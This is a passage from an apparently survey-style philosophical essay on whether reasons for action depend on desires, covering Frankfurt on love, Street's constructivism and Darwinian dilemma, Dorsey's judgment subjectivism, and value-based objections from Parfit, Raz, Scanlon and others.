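Frankfurt nevertheless relies on this lack of control to explain why reasons are not simply up to us. He calls it "volitional necessity", a limit on what a person can bring herself to care about or do. In the second lecture, he introduces the idea through Hume's claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no mistake in logic, but he thinks anyone who had it would be mad, and he means "mad" literally, as a description of a defect in the will. Someone who weighed the two options and decided to spare the world would be defective too, because a rational person could not treat destroying it as an option. Frankfurt calls such choices "unthinkable", as opposed to inconceivable.

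Normative realists, who believe that some things are important whatever anyone's attitudes, can simply say that such choices are unthinkable because we recognise that the world matters more than a finger, and cannot then choose as though it didn't. Robert Adams adds that people who take questions of value seriously watch for mistakes, which suggests that there is something independent to be mistaken about. Frankfurt agrees that there is a reality we can get wrong, but he locates it in our own wills. We may be wrong about which things we love, or about what those things are like. We may also discover that two things we love conflict, and decide between them once we understand both better. Frankfurt thinks "there is nothing else to get right" once we know all the relevant facts about ourselves and what we love.

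Some of these necessities are nearly universal. People cannot help caring about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury and chronic suffering, having some contact with others and escaping endless boredom. Frankfurt admits that it is logically possible for a person to love suffering for its own sake. We could not understand such a person, but he would not have made an error that we could point out to him. Other necessities are individual, such as a woman's love for her sister, and these may change over time.

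Volitional necessity also differs from addiction. An addict may be unable to resist a drug that he wishes he did not want, so its power over him is coercive. A wholehearted lover cannot help loving but does not want to stop, so Frankfurt regards the authority of love as legitimate. He also thinks that people without any volitional necessities would have nothing to guide their choices, which would then be arbitrary. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* rejects this last claim and argues that people can form their cares autonomously without such necessities.

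Frankfurt's account explains why we cannot change our reasons at will. But realists deny that reasons depend on our attitudes, even those we cannot control. A man with a phobia of moths cannot help fearing them, but his fear does not make them dangerous. Frankfurt would say that importance, unlike danger, has no source outside our attitudes. He may be right, but the fact that we cannot help caring about something does not show that he is.

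Moran questions how much follows just from people's lack of control over love. People lack immediate control over most things, including remembering a name and getting to work in the morning. They also cannot choose their beliefs at will, but they can reason about what to believe and revise their beliefs in light of evidence. So there may be reasons for loving someone even though nobody can decide to do so.

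### Cracks in the pavement

On Frankfurt's theory, a person may wholeheartedly care about anything he is able to care about. In the 1982 essay, Frankfurt saw that if a thing is important to someone only because he cares about it, its importance cannot show that his caring is justified. He suggested that the value of caring itself justifies it, so people should choose things they are able to care about. As Soble reports, Annette Baier objected the same year that this test cannot distinguish caring about Nazism from caring about the environment.

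Susan Wolf raised a similar objection in 2002. She agrees with Frankfurt that love need not be proportionate to merit, and that whether a person should care about something depends partly on her affinity for it. But Wolf thinks it also matters how far the object is worth caring about and whether caring about it is likely to produce anything else of value. Hitler's devotion to Nazism fails on both counts.

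In a published reply, which Soble quotes, Frankfurt said that if a man could care only about avoiding cracks in the pavement, it would be better for him to care about that than about nothing. Frankfurt accepted that Nazism was "a dreadful evil" but denied that this made it unsuitable for Hitler to love. He argued that an immoral life may be good for the person who lives it, and that "morality has no independent claim in determining what to care about."

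The reply is consistent, but it depends on the value of caring as such, and Soble asks where that value comes from. If caring is valuable whether or not anyone cares about it, at least one thing has inherent importance. If it is valuable only because people care about caring, its value cannot justify them in caring about it. Frankfurt's later work suggests he would accept the second option. He thinks a life without love would be unbearably boring, and that human beings cannot help wanting to avoid boredom. This explains why we value caring, but it gives up the justification Frankfurt sought in his 1982 essay.

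In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2010) agrees with Frankfurt that love gives people reasons distinct from those of self-interest and morality. A woman who stays up all night sewing her daughter's Halloween costume, for example, is acting for neither of those kinds of reason. But Wolf holds that love can be misplaced, and that only some reasons of love are good ones. One of her examples is a teenager who becomes enamoured of a cult and signs over his trust fund to it. Frankfurt can explain what has gone wrong if the teenager has misunderstood the cult or neglected something he loves more.

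Wolf's other examples are harder to explain in this way. In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone uphill forever, and each time it rolls back down. Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on him and injected him with a substance that made him love stone-rolling more than anything else. This Sisyphus is wholehearted and need not be mistaken about the stone or himself. Taylor thought his life would then be good, but Wolf thinks it would still lack meaning, because meaning requires loving something worthy of love. A subjectivist could agree with her and still insist that Sisyphus has every reason to roll his stone. It is harder to claim that the gods did him as much good as if they had given him a love of music and an instrument to play. Frankfurt could appeal to other things human beings cannot help wanting, such as company and variety, but the injection might have removed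 those wants too.

Frankfurt accepts that some conflicts between people who love different things have no rational solution. He says that if others are wholeheartedly committed to destroying what we love, there may be nothing to do but "to separate or to slug it out." He regards this as a fact of life rather than a defect in his theory.

### The value of a divided will

One can question the importance Frankfurt gives to being wholehearted, even if the object of love is beyond criticism. In *The Reasons of Love*, he compares a divided will to self-contradiction in thought, because someone who both wants and does not want to love something will defeat her own efforts. He also thinks that a united will is a kind of freedom, since nothing within the person obstructs her. He recognises that a wholehearted person can still be very wicked.

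Quinn agrees that endless indecision can paralyse people, but he doubts that inner conflict is always bad. Many things are worth caring about, and some of them conflict, so a good life may depend more on managing ambivalence than on getting rid of it. Quinn's example is Augustine, whose *Confessions* describes how his will was divided before his conversion. Augustine went on to do a great deal of creative work, which Quinn attributes partly to the crisis. The division could still have been bad while it lasted, as Frankfurt thinks, since Augustine also had to resolve it. Moran goes further and asks why desires need any unity beyond not getting in each other's way. A person can enjoy both Schubert and the blues singer John Lee Hooker, and care about both tennis and global warming, without fitting them into a single scheme.

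In the lectures, Frankfurt stipulates for simplicity that lovers are never ambivalent. He mentions in a footnote that some inner conflicts may be impossible to resolve, and that the person must then cut herself off from one part of herself or endure the turmoil. But he also calls wholehearted love the only legitimate authority for deciding what to care about, which makes it unclear what he should say about someone who remains divided. Suppose a nun loves both her order and a man she could marry, and part of her wishes she were free of each love. It seems natural to say that she has strong reasons on both sides, and that this is why the choice is so painful. If only wholehearted love had authority, neither love could settle what she should care about. Frankfurt can allow that both loves give her reasons, but he must then admit that an attitude can have authority for a person who is not wholehearted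 about it.

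## Street and Dorsey on value judgements as the source of reasons

Frankfurt thought that love gives people reasons whether or not they judge its object to be valuable. Sharon Street and Dale Dorsey instead trace reasons to such judgements, in which a person takes something to be good or to be a reason. A person's wants can conflict without any mistake, but one judgement can contradict another or commit the person to a further one.

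### Reasons from one's own standpoint

Street calls her view Humean constructivism and set it out in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008). Selim Berker, in a seminar handout called *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), states its central claim roughly as follows:

*A fact is a reason for A to do Y if and only if, and because, the judgement that it is such a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgements about reasons.*

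A judgement withstands scrutiny, roughly, if it follows from the person's other judgements together with the non-normative facts, including facts she doesn't know. Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately and knows that flying is the only way. Street thinks she cannot, with all this clearly in mind, also judge that she has no reason to board a plane. If she says she has no reason to board one, she doesn't really think she must get to Rome. And if she has not yet learned that flying is the only way, her judgement about Rome and that fact together already give her a reason to fly.

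Desires don't carry commitments of this kind. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) recounts Street's example of a man who will die unless he has a diseased leg amputated. He can want to live and also want to keep the leg, and he may have no desire for the operation. But if he judges that he has conclusive reason to go on living, he is committed to thinking he has a reason to have the operation. A desire theorist can say that he has this reason too, but she needs a separate principle that a desire for an end gives reasons to take the means. Street thinks the link between ends and means is part of what it is to judge that one has a reason.

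The theory allows people to be wrong about their own reasons. In one of Berker's examples, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chilli in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts. Because it does, her two judgements conflict. Street would settle the conflict by asking which judgement is more deeply Beth's, which depends on how strongly she holds each one and how close it is to the centre of her web of judgements. Most of what Beth plans to do requires her to be alive, while little depends on her eating the chilli, so by her own standards she is mistaken in thinking she should eat it.

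Berker doubts that Street can reach these results just by analysing what it is to value something. Suppose Ann judges that Ben has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and flying is the only way. From Ann's standpoint, it follows that Ben has a reason to fly, but her opinion doesn't give him one. Street therefore needs the further claim that each person's *own* standpoint determines her reasons. In response to a related worry, she says that we are asking about the agent's reasons and nobody else's, and that we should identify an agent with what she values most strongly and centrally. Berker answers that this too is a substantive claim about reasons, and he seems to be right. The claim may still be true, but Street has to argue for it as other subjectivists do.

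### Why valuing has no content of its own

Korsgaard also thinks that a person's reasons come from that person's own standpoint. In her Kantian version of constructivism, people need reasons only because they are reflective human beings, so anyone who values anything must value her own humanity. Consistency then requires her to value the humanity of others. Street takes this to mean that moral requirements withstand scrutiny from every standpoint, but Berker thinks Street misreads Korsgaard.

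Street holds that having an end commits a person to the means, but that valuing as such does not commit anyone to particular ends. Reflection always tests some value judgements against others, so someone who tried to set all of hers aside at once would have no standard for deciding what to value. What a person has reason to do therefore depends on the values she happens to start with. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula could have every reason to torture people for fun. Other philosophers who start from the agent's attitudes, such as Julia Markovits, try to avoid this result with Kantian arguments.

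The example of Rome gives Street some support. A woman who says that she must get to Rome but that she has no reason at all to travel seems not to mean what she says. We can easily understand someone who cares about her garden and her sister but attaches no value to humanity in general. This doesn't settle the matter, since people can hold inconsistent views for years without noticing, but Kantians still have to show where the inconsistency is.

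### The Darwinian dilemma

Street's best-known argument is against realists, who hold that some truths about value are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she begins by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that saw a threat to their lives as a reason to approach it would have left few descendants. Most people think they have reason to survive, to put their own children before strangers and to return favours, as evolutionary theory would lead us to expect.

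Street thinks that selection influenced these judgements indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it. If we had evolved as social insects did, we might care about our own survival only as far as it helped the community. Street admits that such claims are speculative, so she makes her argument conditional on their being roughly right.

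Realists have to explain how natural selection's influence on our value judgements is related to the independent truths they believe in. If there is no relation, Street argues, forming value judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might reach the truth by luck, but there are so many possible values that most of our judgements would probably be false. Reflection could not reliably correct these errors if selection had distorted all our value judgements, because we use some of those judgements to assess others.

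Another possibility is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Its rival, the adaptive link account, says that value judgements were useful because they connected people's circumstances with helpful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore had more surviving descendants. The truth of the judgement adds nothing to this explanation. Recognising that there is a fire nearby is useful because fires burn people, but it is unclear how recognising an independent truth about value would have helped anyone.

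Street argues that the adaptive link account also explains more. People strongly tend to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of their own group. Realists who reject that judgement cannot explain the tendency by saying that it tracks the truth. The adaptive link account can explain it by the fact that people who favoured their own group were mostly helping relatives and those likely to return the help.

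If value depends on our attitudes, the dilemma disappears. Evolution helped shape our attitudes, and these determine what is valuable for us, so it is no coincidence that we value many of the things that helped our ancestors survive. Street adds that any good causal explanation of our values that leaves out independent truths would raise the same problem, provided that the causes had a large enough influence.

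### How realists answer

Some realists accept the second option. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. Others suggest that our grasp of value is a by-product of some other useful ability, as our capacity for astrophysics presumably is. Street replies that an ability to detect independent truths about value would be too specialised to arise by accident, just as the fully developed human eye could not have been a side effect of selection for something else.

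The main realist reply explains the overlap without claiming that the truth of our value judgements influenced selection. Survival usually is good, a realist may say, and selection led us to think so, which pushed us towards a true belief. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues similarly about the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, evolution has led us to many true judgements by making us seek pleasure and avoid pain. If it is false, many of our judgements are mistaken, and realists should accept the sceptical result. Either way, he argues, the dilemma raises no new problem for realists.

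Parfit answered Street in a similar way. She responded in *Nothing "Really" Matters, but That's Not What Matters*, her essay for *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a collection about Parfit's work edited by Peter Singer. She objects that such explanations use the content of a judgement to vindicate the process that produced it. Richard Chappell replies in the same collection that realists may rely on all their beliefs, including those about value, and should reject her demand for anything more. Sepielli, in a review of the collection, finds the demand more reasonable than Chappell does. He says that we can explain why our perception of ordinary objects is reliable, and that we would trust it less if we could not.

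The realist's explanation is consistent, but other creatures, such as intelligent social insects, could give it too. They could say that individual survival matters only for the good of the colony, and that natural selection fortunately led them to see this. They would be relying on their values exactly as we rely on ours. Realists can still insist that we are right and the insects are wrong, but the explanation gives neither side any evidence that natural selection led it to the truth.

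A different worry is that Street's argument proves too much. As Berker explains in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), many critics think it would equally refute realism about reasons for belief. It is much harder to accept that a person's reasons to believe that the river is rising depend on her attitudes than that her reasons to go dancing do. Street accepts that the argument extends this far. Readers who find that result incredible will suspect that something is wrong with the argument, even if they can't say what.

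### Whether the dilemma supports subjectivism

Even if the dilemma refutes realism, it does not favour subjectivism over every other alternative. By Street's classification, Kantian constructivists escape it too, because they also deny that value is independent of the standpoint of valuing creatures. So does a view like James's, on which value depends on what anybody demands. Joyce, who thinks moral judgements are untrue, can accept the sceptical conclusion about morality. Street also sets aside quasi-realism, on which value judgements express attitudes but can still properly be called true. Within subjectivism, the argument does not favour value judgements over desires as the source of reasons, since Street counts both as evaluative attitudes and says Railton's and Lewis's theories escape the dilemma.

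The dilemma may even threaten some subjectivists. A subjectivist could hold that a person's desires determine her reasons and that this principle is true whatever anyone's attitudes are. Berker points out that Street's argument then seems to apply to the principle itself. To escape completely, a subjectivist would have to say that the principle depends on attitudes, that its dependence on attitudes also depends on attitudes, and so on without end. Berker notes that Williams and Lewis, whom Street regards as anti-realists, might then no longer count as such. Sobel's subjectivism, which is compatible with non-naturalism, faces the same question.

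Street replies that anti-realists need not rely on their own substantive values to reach their theory, since an alien with completely different values could consider the same arguments and reach the same conclusion. But if Berker is right that constructivism depends on a substantive claim about whose standpoint matters, the alien might reject that claim, and Street would need to explain why we should trust our own acceptance of it.

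### Whether anything would matter

Parfit thought that if there are no objective normative truths, nothing matters. According to Times Higher Education's review of the third volume of his *On What Matters*, he also thought that he would then have wasted his life. Subjectivists often answer that it is enough for things to matter to people. Parfit, quoted in the profile *How To Be Good*, compared them to someone who concedes that God doesn't exist in the believer's sense but adds that "God is love, and some people love each other."

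He had two grounds for this. One was his objection to Williams, that defining reasons in terms of a person's motives leaves out what makes reasons normative. The other was that decisions based on our most basic desires are arbitrary if no reasons support those desires.

Street's answer, summarised in the title of her essay, is that nothing "really" matters, if this means mattering independently of every creature that values anything, but that we don't need this kind of mattering. She also denies that her view is about the meaning of the word "reason". Reitsma cites her remark that we know reasons from a conscious experience familiar to us all, that of something counting in favour of a response. Street can therefore mean the same as Parfit by "reason" and disagree with him only about what makes statements about reasons true.

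This largely answers the comparison with God, because the person who redefines God as love has changed the subject and Street has not. A father who sits up all night with a feverish child takes the fever as a reason to stay awake, and it would be very strange for him to go to bed after reading an argument against realism. Parfit could say that if realism were false, the father would still care but would have no reason to stay. But this follows only if reasons must be independent of attitudes, which Street denies. In the same collection, Larry Temkin argues that many positions lie between Parfit's robust values and nihilism, including views on which values depend on minds.

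Parfit is right, however, that subjectivism leaves out something many people want. Street cannot say that someone's values are mistaken as a whole if they are all coherent and well informed. Her view also has an odd consequence for someone deeply convinced that only objective reasons are reasons. If there are no objective reasons, he may have no reasons at all by his own standards, unless he holds another conviction more deeply, such as that his daughter's suffering matters.

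### Dorsey on believing that something is good

Dorsey's *Subjectivism without Desire* (*The Philosophical Review*, 2012) is about well-being, not reasons for action. In the abstract, he defines subjectivism as the view that something is intrinsically good for a person if and only if, and to the extent that, she values it under the proper conditions. To derive a theory of reasons from this, one would have to add that people have reason to pursue their own good.

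Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, explains Dorsey's argument for basing a person's good on her beliefs. Subjectivists want to deny that something completely alien to a person could be good for her. Dorsey thinks that basing her good on her desires doesn't guarantee this. A recovering addict may crave a drug that he doesn't value, and it would be alienating to tell him that taking it is good for him. His good must therefore depend on what he values, and Dorsey holds that to value something in the relevant way is to believe, under the proper conditions, that it is good for oneself.

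Dorsey sets two conditions to exclude defective beliefs. Someone may believe that being a philosopher is good for her but that reading, writing and arguing are not, so he requires her beliefs to be coherent. Or her only reason for believing that being a philosopher is good for her may be that she expects it to bring fame and fortune, so he also requires that she has fully considered what a philosopher's life is like. On his view, something is good for a person if and only if she would believe it was good for her once her beliefs were coherent and she had fully considered it.

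The case of the addict is also Dorsey's best answer to Sobel, who doubts that believing something is good could make it good. The addict's conviction seems to represent him better than his craving does. But he presumably also wants to be free of the drug, and Frankfurt would add that he rejects the craving. A desire theorist can use either fact to explain why the drug is not good for him. The woman who believes opera is good for her but is bored by every performance is a better test, because only her belief suggests that opera is good for her. It is hard to believe that another boring evening would benefit her just because she thinks it would.

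Dorsey's theory also makes it difficult to see what a person is supposed to consider when she judges whether something is good for her. A woman wondering whether life in a convent would be good for her might think about the silence, the prayers and the company. On Dorsey's view, her conclusion will be correct because it is the one she would reach after full consideration, but she can't use this fact to reach it. She could ask whether she would love the life, but then her love, rather than her judgement, seems to be what makes it good for her. If she asks instead whether the life has some worth of its own, she is thinking as an objectivist does. Sobel's objection therefore seems sound, at least against views on which the judgement is an ordinary belief.

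This objection has less force against Street, who says that judgements about reasons differ from beliefs because they motivate by their nature. This brings them closer to the favouring attitudes Sobel prefers. But Berker points out that Street must then deny either that such judgements can be knowledge or that knowledge requires belief.

Kelley's own objection concerns people who believe that nothing is good or bad for anyone. Felicity is persuaded of this in a graduate seminar. She goes on to have a happy marriage, loving children and a successful career, and dies peacefully at eighty-five. Mallory accepts the same arguments and is later imprisoned, abandoned by her family and tortured every day until she dies. Both women's beliefs are coherent, and we can suppose that both have considered everything relevant. Dorsey's theory then implies that, after they accepted the arguments, nothing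 benefited Felicity or harmed Mallory, and the rest of Felicity's life was no better for her than the rest of Mallory's was for Mallory.

Dorsey might insist that nobody who screams under torture really believes that the torture isn't bad for her. But people can sincerely hold philosophical views that they don't live by, and Mallory's screams are better evidence of what she feels than of what she believes. Street can more easily answer the same problem about reasons. She counts unreflective reactions among our evaluative attitudes, and thinks that a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it unreflectively takes it to count in favour of making it stop. On her view, Mallory can therefore have a reason to escape whatever she concluded in the seminar, but that reason comes from an attitude much closer to hating the pain than to holding an opinion about it.

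## The opposing view that reasons come from what is worth wanting

Schroeder, Frankfurt and Street disagree about which of a person's attitudes give her reasons. Defenders of the value-based view think none of her attitudes do, and that reasons come from the things she might want. Suppose a man has collapsed in the street and a passer-by wants to call an ambulance. On the value-based view, her reason to call is that it would save his life, and she would have the same reason if she didn't want to call. Parfit calls such reasons "object-given" because they come from facts about the object of a desire or aim. He contrasts them with "subject-given" reasons, which would come from facts about the person who has the desire or aim.

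Despite its name, the view does not require value to be more basic than reasons. As Heathwood explains, some of its defenders say that the passer-by has a reason to call because it would be good for the man to live. Others say that the fact that she would save a life is itself a reason, and that calling an outcome good only means that there are reasons to want it.

Parfit accepts that we often have reason to do something because it would achieve one of our aims. But he thinks these reasons get their force from whatever gives us reason to have that aim. A student practises scales because she wants to play the piano well. On his view, if nothing made playing well worth wanting, wanting it would not give her a reason to practise.

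According to Heathwood, perhaps the best argument for this view is that subjectivism makes reasons depend on something arbitrary. If a desire is the ultimate source of a reason, there cannot be a reason to have that desire, since that further reason would then be the source. So if we keep asking the student why she wants what she wants, a subjectivist must say that she will eventually reach something she wants for its own sake but has no reason to want. Parfit concludes that desire-based theories are "built on sand." A value-based theorist's answers also end, but with something she thinks there is reason to want for its own sake. Michael Smith hoped to avoid the problem by showing that all fully rational people would share certain desires. Heathwood replies that they would still have no reason to have those desires rather than no desires at all.

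The argument will persuade anyone who thinks that only something with a justification can justify anything else, but subjectivists deny this. They can add that a desire may lack a justification without being random or easy to give up. On Frankfurt's account, a father's love for his children is like this. Value-based theorists must also treat some claims as basic, such as the claim that friendship is worth wanting. So the argument shows what subjectivists must accept, but not that they are wrong to accept it.

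Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, doubts Parfit's claim that the concept of a reason is too basic to define, because we seem able to define reasons for belief. Someone's fingerprints on a gun are a reason to believe that he held it because they are evidence that he did. If "reason" means the same in other cases, we should be able to define reasons for desire too. Smith favours Judith Jarvis Thomson's proposal that a reason to want something is evidence that it is desirable. Value-based theorists could accept this and still hold that what is desirable does not depend on us.

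### Wanting things for reasons

Joseph Raz supports the value-based view by pointing out that we usually want things for reasons. A woman might want to move to Lisbon, for example, because her sister lives there, the work is interesting and the winters are mild. If none of this were true, she would probably stop wanting to go. And if she listed the points in favour of moving, it would be odd to add her desire to move as a fourth. Tanyi (2006), in *An Essay on the Desire-Based Reasons Model*, states this kind of argument with two premises, that desires rest on reasons and that they pass on the force of those reasons without adding to it. The conclusion is that desires are not themselves a source of reasons.

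Schroeder could agree that the desire does not belong on the list, because on his theory it is a background condition that explains why the points on the list are reasons for her. A subjectivist can also say that the woman wants to live in Lisbon because of other things she wants, such as her sister's company. The argument therefore succeeds only if even our most basic desires rest on reasons. Tanyi defends this claim against several apparent exceptions, including urges and desires for pleasure. Raz and Scanlon are more cautious, and Heathwood notes that both leave open whether desires give reasons in a few trivial cases.

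Scanlon goes further than Raz by explaining desire itself in terms of reasons. Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, report that Scanlon used to think the idea of a desire was clearer than that of a reason, but decided that he had got things "almost exactly backward." On his account, to want something is, roughly, to have one's attention drawn repeatedly to considerations that seem to count in its favour. A man who wants a new computer keeps looking at advertisements, and the features of the new models keep striking him as reasons to buy one. These appearances can persist against a person's better judgment, as when an ex-smoker wants a cigarette while being sure that she has no good reason to smoke it. If Scanlon is right, a desire involves the appearance of a reason but does not create one.

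Copp and Sobel object that a baby can want its mother to pick it up, and a cat can want things, though neither has any idea of a reason. They also imagine that the man with the advertisements calls his interest a compulsive preoccupation and insists that he doesn't want a computer. Scanlon could limit his account to creatures that can think about reasons. But he would then have to admit that a desire can be something simpler than an apparent reason, and a subjectivist could ask why this simpler state doesn't give reasons to adults.

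### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that makes him try to turn on any radio he sees that is off. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that this is not a reflex, because a man in this state will enter a room if he believes there is a radio in it, but not if he believes that someone has wired the radio to explosives. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and finds nothing appealing about turning the radios on. Quinn thought that the state might explain why the man turns on a radio, but that it "does not make the act sensible."

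Quinn's example seems to show that a bare disposition to do something, even one that works together with the person's beliefs, does not justify doing it. This is a problem for anyone who defines desires as dispositions to act and thinks that every desire gives a reason. It also weakens the idea that desires are well suited to explain reasons because desires and reasons both pull at us, since something pulls at the man in the example too.

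But Quinn drew the stronger conclusion that the man has no reason because he doesn't think turning on radios leads to anything good. The example can't establish this because the man lacks pleasure, curiosity and felt attraction as well as any belief about value, so we can't tell which of these would give him a reason.

Subjectivists can therefore reply that real desires involve more than this man's disposition to turn on radios. Smithies and Weiss think that he has no desire to turn them on, because he has no disposition to feel attracted to doing so. If he did feel attracted to it for its own sake, they say, he would have some reason to do it. They distinguish attraction from compulsion, since someone can feel an irresistible urge to vomit without finding the prospect at all appealing. Pineda-Oliva, in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, argues instead that motivation is enough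 for desire. A subjectivist who accepts his view would have to say that only some desires give reasons.

Whether this reply reintroduces value depends on what the man is missing. If he lacks pleasure, value-based theorists will say that pleasure would give him a reason because it is worth having, a claim central to the dispute about matters of taste. If he lacks attention to apparent reasons, as Scanlon thinks, he would have to see something good about turning on radios, so the reply does reintroduce value. Felt attraction is a harder case. The feeling might represent turning on radios as good, in which case its authority would seem to depend on whether doing so really is good. Or it might just be a positive way of thinking about the act, without representing it as good. Smithies and Weiss lean towards the second view.

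Yet they also say that feeling attracted to an act gives someone reason to believe it has value, and that this can be enough to give her a reason to do it. They can say this because they are asking what it is rational to do with limited information. In that sense, the man who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason to drink. Subjectivists who deny that he has one need a different answer, because an appearance of value gives no reason to someone who knows it is false. They should say that attraction is a way of favouring something rather than evidence of its value. This keeps value out of the theory, but they still have to explain why a pull the man feels would give him a reason when one he doesn't feel would not. They could say that the feeling is part of the man's point of view, but the father in Frankfurt's example might say that his sudden desire to kill his son was not part of his point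 of view.

### Counting grass and starving for a figure

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls accepted that counting grass was good for him. Critics of subjectivism think the man is wasting his time, however much he wants to count grass.

Sobel replies that we seldom imagine the case in enough detail. If the man would prefer friends and more meaningful activities once he had tried them, a subjectivist can agree that he should stop counting. The example is a problem for subjectivism only if he understands exactly what the alternatives would be like, still prefers the grass and never regrets his choice. In that case, Sobel thinks it is less clear that the man would be better off going back to the party. He also suspects that we don't think hard about what life is like for someone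 with very unfamiliar concerns. Nearly everyone wants company and variety, so we may assume without noticing that the grass-counter does too.

These details weaken the objection, since much of what seems sad about the man's life is that he might be missing something he would love. But his lack of regret proves less than his understanding of the alternatives does. Sisyphus would have no regrets either if an injection made him love rolling his stone. Sobel may be right about why many people react as they do, but someone could imagine the man's life accurately and still think it a waste.

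Sobel wants subjectivists to fill in the details of the other alleged counterexamples too. Allan Gibbard imagined a harder one, in which a perfectly coherent woman would rather starve to death than be plump enough to stay alive. Behrends (2016), in *Normative Source and Extensional Adequacy*, calls her Beatrice and stresses that she is very unlike real people with anorexia. We can learn little from the fact that she never regrets her choice, because she dies as a result of it.

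Street thinks that if we really imagined such a woman, we would either lose our confidence about the case or agree that she might well have most reason to starve. Street compares her to a mountaineer who accepts a huge risk of dying for a few moments on the summit of K2. Behrends replies that the mountaineer might survive, whereas Beatrice is certain to die, and that climbing K2 is an achievement that takes skill. He adds that we might give up trying to dissuade her and say "do whatever floats your boat" without believing that she has most reason to starve. He thinks both Beatrice and the mountaineer are making a mistake, because they give up other valuable options. His point about achievement is a good one, since many people admire the climb, and our respect for the mountaineer's choice may not depend only on how much he wants to climb.

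Behrends also denies that critics beg the question when they rely on such cases. Judging that Beatrice should not starve herself does not require assuming any theory about why. Subjectivists rely on the same kind of judgment when they adjust their theories so that the man with the petrol has no reason to drink it.

### All or none

Parfit turned cases of this kind into what he called the All or None argument. Behrends quotes it in full, and it goes roughly as follows:

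1. If desires give reasons, all that matters is whether an act would fulfil the desires that a person has after ideal deliberation for things she wants for their own sake. What these desires are for is irrelevant.
2. So either all such desires give reasons or none of them do.
3. If they all did, someone could have decisive reason to cause herself agony for its own sake, to waste her life or to pursue other bad or worthless aims.
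4. Nobody could have such reasons.
5. So none of these desires gives anyone a reason.

The conclusion goes beyond denying subjectivism. It implies that Ronnie's desire to dance gives him no reason to go to the party.

Behrends thinks subjectivists cannot reject the first premise, because they would then have to say that some desires give no reasons on account of what they are for. But he corrects two details of the argument. A prisoner who wants to visit Seattle but can do nothing to get there has no reason to do anything about it, so premise 2 should say that either all such desires *could* give reasons or none could. And if Beatrice must either starve or die in some other equally bad way, her preference seems to give her decisive reason to starve, so premise 4 should cover only cases in which the person could avoid such an outcome. Neither correction helps subjectivists, since in the original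 case Beatrice can get what she wants and has the option of living.

His main objection is to premise 3. Perhaps every such desire gives a reason, but there are also reasons that come from what is good or bad whatever anyone wants. Beatrice's desire would then give her some reason to starve, and the badness of her death would give her a stronger reason not to. Behrends calls this view "source hybridism", and Ruth Chang defends a version of it. Subjectivists can't use this reply because they don't believe in reasons that are independent of what anyone wants. Schroeder's idea that almost any desire can support the same reason doesn't help them, since eating would serve nothing that Beatrice wants. They might follow Velleman and say that every agent must have some particular desire, such as a desire to understand herself. But Behrends points out that this desire would probably give Beatrice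 a further reason to starve, since she would make less sense to herself if she abandoned what she valued most.

Behrends is right that Parfit's conclusion is too strong. The choice between two equally bad deaths is good evidence that wanting something can count in its favour even when the thing is bad. But Behrends's own view requires that the badness of starving always outweigh the desire to starve. If a reason's weight rises without limit as the desire behind it gets stronger, a strong enough desire could outweigh the badness. Behrends replies that we should reject any account of weight that allows this, for the same reason that we should reject subjectivism. His reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Street about Beatrice.

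### Bootstrapping and relative oughts

Critics of desire-based theories also object that wanting to do something wicked or foolish isn't enough to make it true that one ought to do it. They call this "bootstrapping" because it resembles trying to lift oneself by one's own bootstraps. Ventham (2025), in *You Only Get Out What You Put In*, defends a simple theory on which every desire produces an "ought", and separates two versions of the objection. The first concerns conflict between oughts. If a woman wants to be a great philosopher but also wants to stay in bed on a cold morning, the theory seems to imply that she both ought and ought not to get up. The second concerns the source of the ought. If someone wants to cause harm, the theory seems to imply that she ought to kick a puppy.

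Ventham answers that each ought is relative to a desire or set of desires. The philosopher ought to get up, given her ambition, and ought to stay in bed, given her wish to stay there. These oughts do not contradict each other, just as there is no contradiction in having both desires. Similarly, someone playing twenty board games online ought to make twenty different moves, one for each game she wants to win. Each ought also has only as much authority as the desire behind it, so a passing whim produces a weak ought. It shares that desire's faults too, so an immoral desire produces an immoral ought. Saying that Beadie ought to kick the puppy, given her desire to cause harm, therefore does not imply that kicking it would be morally right or what she ought to do overall.

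This deals with the charge of contradiction. Ventham is also happy for critics to call these oughts "reasons", which makes the claim about Beadie sound much like Schroeder's claim that Aunt Margaret has a reason to build her spacecraft. But someone deciding what to do needs a single answer. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects to such relative oughts because we want to know what we ought to do in the sense that matters for deliberation. Ventham replies that all these oughts matter for deliberation, just as gravity, a breeze and the weight of a hat all act on a person walking across a room in one direction. The comparison helps, but physical forces combine according to a known law, and the theory needs something similar for oughts.

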